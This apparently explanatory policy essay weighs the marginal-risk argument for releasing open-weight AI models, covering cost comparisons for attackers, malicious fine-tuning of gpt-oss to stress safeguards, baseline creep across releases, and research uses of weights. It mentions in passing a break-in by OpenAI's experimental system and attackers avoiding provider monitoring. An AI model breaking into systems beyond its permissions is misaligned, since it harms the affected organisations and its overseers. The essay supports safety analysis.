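OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it added to what was already there. The argument has three premises: attackers can already get similar capability elsewhere, the new model would add little to the harm they can do, and its benefits are large enough to outweigh that addition. In simplified form,

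added risk = harm possible with the new model after tampering − harm possible with the best alternative already available

The result depends on which alternative the developer compares the release with. If closed models count, almost any open-weight release looks harmless, because the best closed models are more capable. But closed models are riskier for attackers to use. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the blogger joshuasaxe181906 compares using a hosted model to hiding in a panopticon, a prison in which guards can watch every cell. An attacker has to hide from the provider and risks exposure later. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on eight processors in a warehouse avoids both problems.

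An open-weight model that only matches an older closed one can still add to the danger by letting attackers use the same ability cheaply and privately. AISI estimates that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

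Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, which is fairer. They maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so their results understate what an attacker could do with the other models and overstate how much gpt-oss added. This error was cautious because it made releasing gpt-oss look riskier. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much.

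Even a correct comparison has a weakness when many developers use it in turn. Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 60 on some test of dangerous ability, that anything above 80 would be unacceptable, and that each developer allows itself to exceed the best existing model by 3 points. After n releases the score is

60 + 3n

In this invented example, the seventh release reaches 81, though no developer has added more than 3 points. Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases doesn't reach a dangerous level through small increases.

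Moonshot's figures show how quickly the baseline can change. The company says it removed the hacking material so that Kimi K3.1 Pro would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, since K3.1 Pro scored 81% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The release added nothing when judged against V4.1-Flash, but almost 48 percentage points when judged against Kimi K3, which was among the leading open-weight models only three months earlier.

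A fixed limit on dangerous ability avoids this problem because it doesn't rise with each release. OpenAI's High threshold works this way, and the altered gpt-oss had to stay below it as well as compare well with other models. But a limit that one company sets for itself does little once another company has released the weights of a model above it. The first company's users then lose the benefits of its model, while attackers can download the other one. The marginal-risk argument is most persuasive for a developer in that position, so the developer that first crosses a threshold bears the most responsibility.

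There is some evidence that GLM-5.3 has done less harm than its test scores might suggest. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that the case for banning open models looks weaker because, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This counts against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about the longer term, because misuse of a private copy may take months to be discovered, if it ever is.

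### What people gain from open weights

AISI lists several benefits of open weights. Users can host the model privately, which keeps confidential records in-house, and the model stays stable because no provider can alter or retire it. Users can also adapt it to narrow tasks, and they pay only for computing.

Defenders can also benefit from released weights. Hugging Face used the model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's experimental system, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different defenders. A company with a skilled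 security team can start using a new model at once, but a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers.

Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model in ways that a hosted service doesn't. A researcher using an ordinary interface sends text and gets text back. With the weights, the researcher can record the model's internal activity, change part of it and see what happens, or fine-tune the model to test how long its safeguards last. Because the weights stay fixed, another team can repeat the experiment on the same model.

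Much of what is known about safeguards came from research that needed access to model weights. Arditi and colleagues used weights to find the refusal direction, and Reblitz-Richardson used them to trace when refusal develops. The TamperBench experiments could not have been run on a closed model without its provider's help. Casper and colleagues add that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. AISI says some of its research on model transparency also needs weights.

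Outsiders can also check how much of a hosted model's behaviour comes from the host. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, with the official weights on another company's service without that filter. The model wrote out its reasoning only on Moonshot's service, so the filter may not explain every difference. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the missing test, in which the model writes out its reasoning without the filter.

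A developer could also get this research without publishing the weights, by letting outside researchers study the model on the developer's machines with access to the model's internal activity. The developer would then choose the researchers and could stop a project it disliked, whereas nobody needs permission to study a downloaded model.

A developer that uses the marginal-risk argument, which holds that a release adds almost nothing to what attackers can do because similar open-weight models already exist, should judge the benefits by the same standard. If such models exist, hospitals can already run them privately and researchers can already use them to study how refusals work, so the developer shouldn't count those uses as benefits of the new release. The release offers only its improvement over the existing models. That may still be valuable, for example to researchers who want to know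 whether findings from small models hold for more capable ones.
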